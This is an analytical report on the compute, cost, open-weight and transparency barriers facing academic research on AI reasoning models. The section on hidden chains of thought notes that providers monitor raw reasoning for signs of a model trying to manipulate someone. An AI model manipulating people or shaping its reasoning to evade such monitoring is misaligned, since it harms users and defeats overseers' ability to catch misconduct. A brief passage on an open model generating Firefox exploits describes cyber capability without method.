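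The survey is small and is now more than two years old. Khandelwal and colleagues advertised it for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and got answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s.

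Volunteers recruited this way aren't a random sample. People frustrated by a shortage of GPUs have more reason to answer, which would make the shortage look worse than it is. People with no GPUs may have left the field, which would make the shortage look milder. The answers also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected universities there to share thousands of H100s.

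The 85% figure sounds worse than it is, because most academics use machines their university owns. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s, an older data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to rent from Amazon for five years. They also showed that four GPUs can do more than many academics assume. With well-chosen settings, four A100s could pre-train a billion-parameter language model in 18 days, instead of the 41 days needed with standard settings.

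Governments also provide shared computers, but researchers at well-resourced universities do most of the computing on them. According to Allen and Taufer, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of users and three quarters of the computing time on national systems between 2014 and 2023.

### GPUs, publications and citations

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers about large AI models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, the same as in the survey. Papers from institutions with more GPUs tended to get more citations, but the correlation was modest. It was stronger for total GPU speed, which also reflects how new the GPUs are.

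They also compared accepted papers with several hundred that were rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR. The rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

Only about 17% of the papers gave the number of GPUs, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 lead authors. For the 140 papers with both a published figure and an author's answer, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% said fewer. Some said they had left experiments out of the final paper. Published figures therefore tend to understate how much hardware a project used, which probably affects Barnett's estimates too.

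*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study and gives more precise effect sizes. It covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. It measures each paper's hardware as the number of GPUs in its largest reported set-up multiplied by the top speed of each GPU. The median paper in 2025 used the equivalent of four A100s.

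They then ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers on the same topic from the same year. Only 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 had enough data. After adjusting for conference, topic, number of authors and number of organisations, papers with ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding hardware to the statistical model explained only 0.4 percentage points more of the variation in citations. When papers were ranked against others from a wider range of fields, the effect fell to 1.3 points and could have been zero.

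Hardware was also much more concentrated than citations or awards. Between 2020 and 2023, the top fifth of papers by hardware had 84 to 90% of all the reported computing speed but received 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

Several biases probably make the link look weaker than it is. Researchers choose topics that suit their equipment, so the sample lacks papers that would have needed a bigger cluster. The conferences also accept only some submissions. If reviewers are impressed by both large experiments and clever ideas, a paper with small experiments needs a better idea to get in, which would partly hide the advantage of having more GPUs. Chen and colleagues also measured the size of the set-up but not how long it ran, so using eight GPUs for an hour counts the same as using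 eight for a month. Other biases make the link look stronger. Famous groups have more GPUs and attract more citations whatever they publish, and when Chen and colleagues adjusted for authors' and institutions' earlier records, the effect shrank from 3.1 to 2.7 points.

Citations are also a poor measure of what a paper adds to frontier capabilities. A useful dataset or survey can be cited thousands of times without making any model better, and companies that keep their methods secret can use an idea without citing it. Frontier companies also announce many of their most important results without submitting them to a conference, so much of the most compute-heavy research isn't in either study. For example, OpenAI announced o1 on its website and didn't explain how it had trained the model.

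A paper that tests a commercial model may report using no GPUs, although the company that made the model used thousands. Small teams that build on other people's models are therefore hard to place in this kind of data, including the teams whose work is most relevant to reasoning.

The citation studies are good evidence that academics can do influential research with a few GPUs. They provide little evidence about whether such groups can improve the best models, because a field could have many influential papers that used few GPUs and still depend on a few companies to improve those models.

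### Whether anyone has studied reasoning separately

None of these studies isolates research on reasoning. Barnett covers only pre-training, as do Gundlach and colleagues. Hao and colleagues didn't treat reasoning as a separate category, and the papers in Chen and colleagues' citation analysis came out before o1. Forethought found no study that measures how the benefits of RL methods for reasoning change with compute. It suspects the benefits grow with compute, because a model has to solve some problems before RL can reinforce its successes, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

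The closest evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a project carried out largely at Meta with researchers from several universities. It doesn't count anyone's output, but it tests whether small experiments can identify the best way to train a reasoning model. The group spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They found that a model's success rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

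success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The ranking of two methods on curves like these can change as computing power increases. Suppose that both start from a success rate of 20% and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 4,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 44% to 40%. They are level at 8,000, and at 16,000 the second leads by 52% to 48%. A team that could use only 4,000 GPU-hours for each method would pick the first, even though the second does better beyond 8,000.

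These numbers are made up, but Khatri and colleagues did find that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with more. Some changes also raised the ceiling with little extra compute. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, a fix MiniMax had already identified, raised it from 52% to 61%. They combined this fix with other published methods into a recipe that beat those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and others. However, they ran all the recipes on their own set-up, and the others might have done better on the models their developers designed them for.

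They also found a partial way around the need for large experiments. If a method is stable, a team can fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest. From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, they accurately predicted its performance at 100,000. In their main experiments, they predicted the second half of 16,000-hour runs from the first. This saves about half of the compute, which is not enough to close the gap between a university and Meta. The table shows how long reasoning projects of different sizes would take on four GPUs, if those GPUs were as fast as the ones each project's team used.

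| Project | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Training s1 | 7 | under 2 hours |
| Training VibeThinker-1.5B | 3,900 | 41 days |
| One 16,000-hour run by Khatri and colleagues | 16,000 | 5.5 months |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 2.9 years |
| All the experiments by Khatri and colleagues | over 400,000 | over 11 years |

Most academics have slower GPUs than these teams did, so the real times would be longer. A typical university group can therefore copy a known recipe on a small model, but would need more than a year to compare ten new RL methods at 4,000 GPU-hours each. Khatri and colleagues say that relying on such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". Their study is the best evidence that this applies to reasoning as well as pre-training, though it covers only one kind of training, mostly on maths.

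## Who can afford long reasoning and who can see it

A group that can't afford to train a reasoning model can still pay to use one. Before reasoning models, everyone who used a given model got roughly the same performance, because the developer paid for training once and each extra answer cost little. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this changes when performance depends on how long a model thinks, because users then pay for performance with every query. Those who can buy more thinking get better answers from the same model. By the time Ord wrote, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute.

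Ord thinks this also makes a model's weights (its parameters) less valuable. Suppose training compute stayed at about GPT-5's level and all further gains came from using 100 times as much inference compute. Someone who downloaded or stole the weights would still have to pay for the inference, which would be most of the cost of running the model at scale. The same chips could also run only a hundredth as many copies.

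He makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks. He has misuse in mind, such as someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, but a research group with a few hundred hard problems is in the same position. It can download a model somewhat behind the best and let it reason for a long time. Unlike big training runs, inference doesn't need all its chips in one place, so the group could also use scattered hardware.

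The group does need enough hardware to load the model. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the group would need at least nine H100s. A typical academic can use four GPUs, which would hold less than half of the model even if they were H100s. Compressed to three bits per parameter, roughly the level Frieder used on a smaller model for the ARC contest, the model would take up about 250 gigabytes and fit on four H100s, though compression can make a model worse.

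Once the model is loaded, running it costs little. It uses 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 10% of peak speed, 40 million tokens would take about eight GPU-hours, or $16 at $2 an hour. A small group would probably run its chips far less efficiently, but even at ten times the cost it would pay $160. OpenAI charges $1,600 for 40 million tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, though Astra is a far better model. Open weights are still worth a lot to a group that has some hardware and runs few queries.

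### What one evaluation costs

Researchers who study the best models usually have to buy tokens from the companies that own them. The cost of testing a model on a benchmark is:

cost = tasks × runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Answering a 1,000-token exam question with 20,000 tokens of output costs 81 cents with Astra and 20 cents with Sol. A 1,000-question exam, run three times to average out random variation, would cost about $2,400 with Astra and $600 with Sol.

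Agents cost more because they reread their own work. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and writes 2,000 tokens at each. Those 100,000 output tokens cost $4 with Astra. Before each step the agent reads everything written so far, which adds up to about 2.5 million input tokens over the task. At the full price that would cost $20, but OpenAI charges 40 cents per million tokens for text the model has recently read, so the reading costs under $2 and the whole task just under $6.

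Real averages are similar. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published leading models' average cost per task on its index, which combines nine tests. One of the tests, FrontierCode 2.0 from the AI company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. The table shows the index averages multiplied by those 396 attempts, though programming tasks alone might cost more or less than the average.

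| Model and effort setting | Average cost per task | 132 tasks, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, maximum | $0.96 | $380 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | $0.98 | $390 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | $1.27 | $500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $6.24 | $2,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $10.04 | $4,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | $13.04 | $5,200 |

A paper that compares a new method with two existing ones on Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at maximum effort, needs nine evaluations. They cost about $21,000 before any trial and error, nearly three times what it cost to train VibeThinker-1.5B. And 132 tasks may be too few. The score of a model that solves about half of them has a standard error of roughly 4 points from the choice of tasks alone, so a 3-point gain could easily be due to chance. Testing the methods on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but halving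 the error still takes four times as many tasks and four times the money.

Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest example of the inequality Ord describes. It scored 58 on the index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost about a tenth as much. The best open-weight models at the time scored 32. A group that can pay only for low effort therefore gets little more from one of the world's best models than it could get from a free model, if it had the hardware to run one.

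Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that testing some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, cost thousands of dollars. They say such costs strain small academic groups and have helped private firms like Artificial Analysis take over much of the testing. Those firms publish only part of their data.

### Why falling prices help some research more than others

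The best reply to Ord is that prices fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices, the whole 198-question test went from costing $59 to costing 8 cents.

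The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond the factor was 5.3. Open-weight models, which many companies sell at close to cost, got 4.6 times cheaper, so the researchers attribute the remaining factor of about 1.15 to shrinking profit margins. They attribute a factor of about 1.4 to better hardware and the remaining 3.2 or so to more efficient models. A group that runs open-weight models on its own GPUs benefits only from the more efficient models until it buys new chips. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had too little data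 to rule out zero improvement.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, covers the whole market and finds that token prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. These estimates depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly rate of price decline changed by two thirds.

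These results can all be right, because a buyer who sticks to the same score saves money, while one who keeps moving to the newest model may not. Someone reproducing an old result is like the first buyer. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get its o3 model's best score on ARC-AGI-1, and within a year or so other systems could do well on the same puzzles for very little. But repeating an experiment exactly requires the original model, not a cheaper one with the same score, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues saw the prices of some old models rise as the cheapest hosts stopped offering them.

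Frontier research is more like the second case. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, though only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading text by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). But in November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score for about 15% of the cost, two months after Astra came out.

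Tests also get harder as models improve, which makes evaluation more expensive even when prices stay the same. Artificial Analysis calculated that GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task on the version of its index in use when the model came out, and $6.24 per task on the October version.

A group can wait for prices to drop. If prices fall 75-fold a year, a tenfold drop takes about six months, and at the average rate it takes about eleven. The leading companies release several models in that time, so the group would be studying models that are no longer at the frontier. Prices might also start to fall more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce is growing three to four times a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold.

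### How far open-weight models trail

Many kinds of research require access to a model's weights. A team can't run RL on a closed model or study its internal computations, so for this work it has to use open-weight models, which are less capable than the best closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, up from about three months in October 2025. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 152 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.

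Newer estimates are mostly longer. The table combines the estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page with one by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Date | What the tests measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
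| August 2026 | Cybersecurity (UK institute) | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |

Since the tests differ, the table doesn't prove that the delay has doubled. The measured delay depends a lot on the type of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis changed its index in October so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

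One explanation is that developers of open models have trained them, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. Another is that the new tests are harder, so they distinguish between models that used to score about the same. In either case, four months is probably too short an estimate for unfamiliar work.

For many questions, a delay of about six months hardly matters. Someone studying how RL changes a model's reasoning can learn a lot from a model that isn't the best. Even in cybersecurity, open models have serious abilities despite the gap. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. The delay matters most to researchers who want to know what the newest models can do, or to build something that beats them.

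### What companies don't show

Researchers can read everything an open-weight model writes, while providers of closed models usually show only part of the reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it would hide the raw chain of thought and show users a summary written by a model. Google and Anthropic showed the full reasoning of some early models but switched to summaries in 2025.

OpenAI gave three reasons for not showing users the raw chain of thought. They were user experience, competitive advantage, and the ability to monitor the chain, for example for signs that the model was trying to manipulate someone. Monitoring works best if the model writes freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the chain to comply with its policies, and it didn't want to show users text without that training.

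The policy blocks any research that depends on the actual text. The s1 team trained its model on Gemini's reasoning, and a summary leaves out most of the steps that a student model would copy. Outsiders also can't check whether a closed model's chain reflects how it reached its answer, or find the step where it went wrong. They can still study cost and accuracy, as Ruiloba Portilla did by comparing tokens and scores, because companies report the number of hidden tokens and charge for them.

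OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also have terms that forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that models copied this way may lack its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the copying undermines American limits on chip exports.

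Spotting fraudulent accounts might stop a campaign of that size but would hardly affect a project like s1, which needed only 1,000 examples. At 20,000 tokens each, those would cost about $200 from GPT-6.2 Sol, and nobody could tell the requests from ordinary use. The main obstacles for a university group are the contract and the hidden reasoning. It may be unclear whether an academic model counts as a competitor, and a careful university may avoid the risk. DeepSeek allows distillation from R1, so a group can legally use an open model as its teacher, but that teacher is already months behind the best models.

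The strictest limit is not releasing a model at all. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, for example. Outsiders can't test such a model, repeat its results or build on it, and they may not know it exists. Ord worries about this most if companies use long reasoning mainly to train better models, because the European Union's rules on powerful models apply only once a company puts a model on the market. A company could then get far ahead without regulators or the public noticing.

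Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero shows how much stronger an internal system could be than a cheap public version. It learned Go by repeatedly searching ahead and then training its network to predict the results of the search. The finished system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a professional player. A company that sold only the fast version of such a system would be withholding most of the system's strength. However, Ord notes that nobody has publicly shown the same process working as well for language models.

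Companies can have good reasons to hold a model back. If an open model six months behind can attack Firefox for $1,000, a stronger one could do more damage, and no company can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The strongest models may also cost too much to serve to millions of people, and withholding a model keeps rivals from distilling it. Outsiders can't easily tell which reasons decided a particular case.

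Private benchmarks cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks secret so they don't end up in training data, which makes the scores more trustworthy. But other researchers can't look at the tasks to see why a model failed, or test their own methods on them.

### What public computers can offer

Governments can help academics train and run open models by buying chips, but this doesn't make companies' models visible. Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. JUPITER, a European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 of them. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had more than 300 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI at the end of 2025 and about 70 times as much as JUPITER. AI researchers also share both machines with scientists in fields such as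 climate and medicine.

That is still plenty for research on reasoning. All the RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues would take more than eleven years on four GPUs, but about three days on all of Isambard-AI. If the machine did nothing else, it could run about 120 projects of that size a year. It could also serve a large open-weight model to many universities at once, giving researchers complete chains of thought without each group having to find nine H100s. How many groups benefit depends on how the operators allocate time, since a few large projects could fill the machine.
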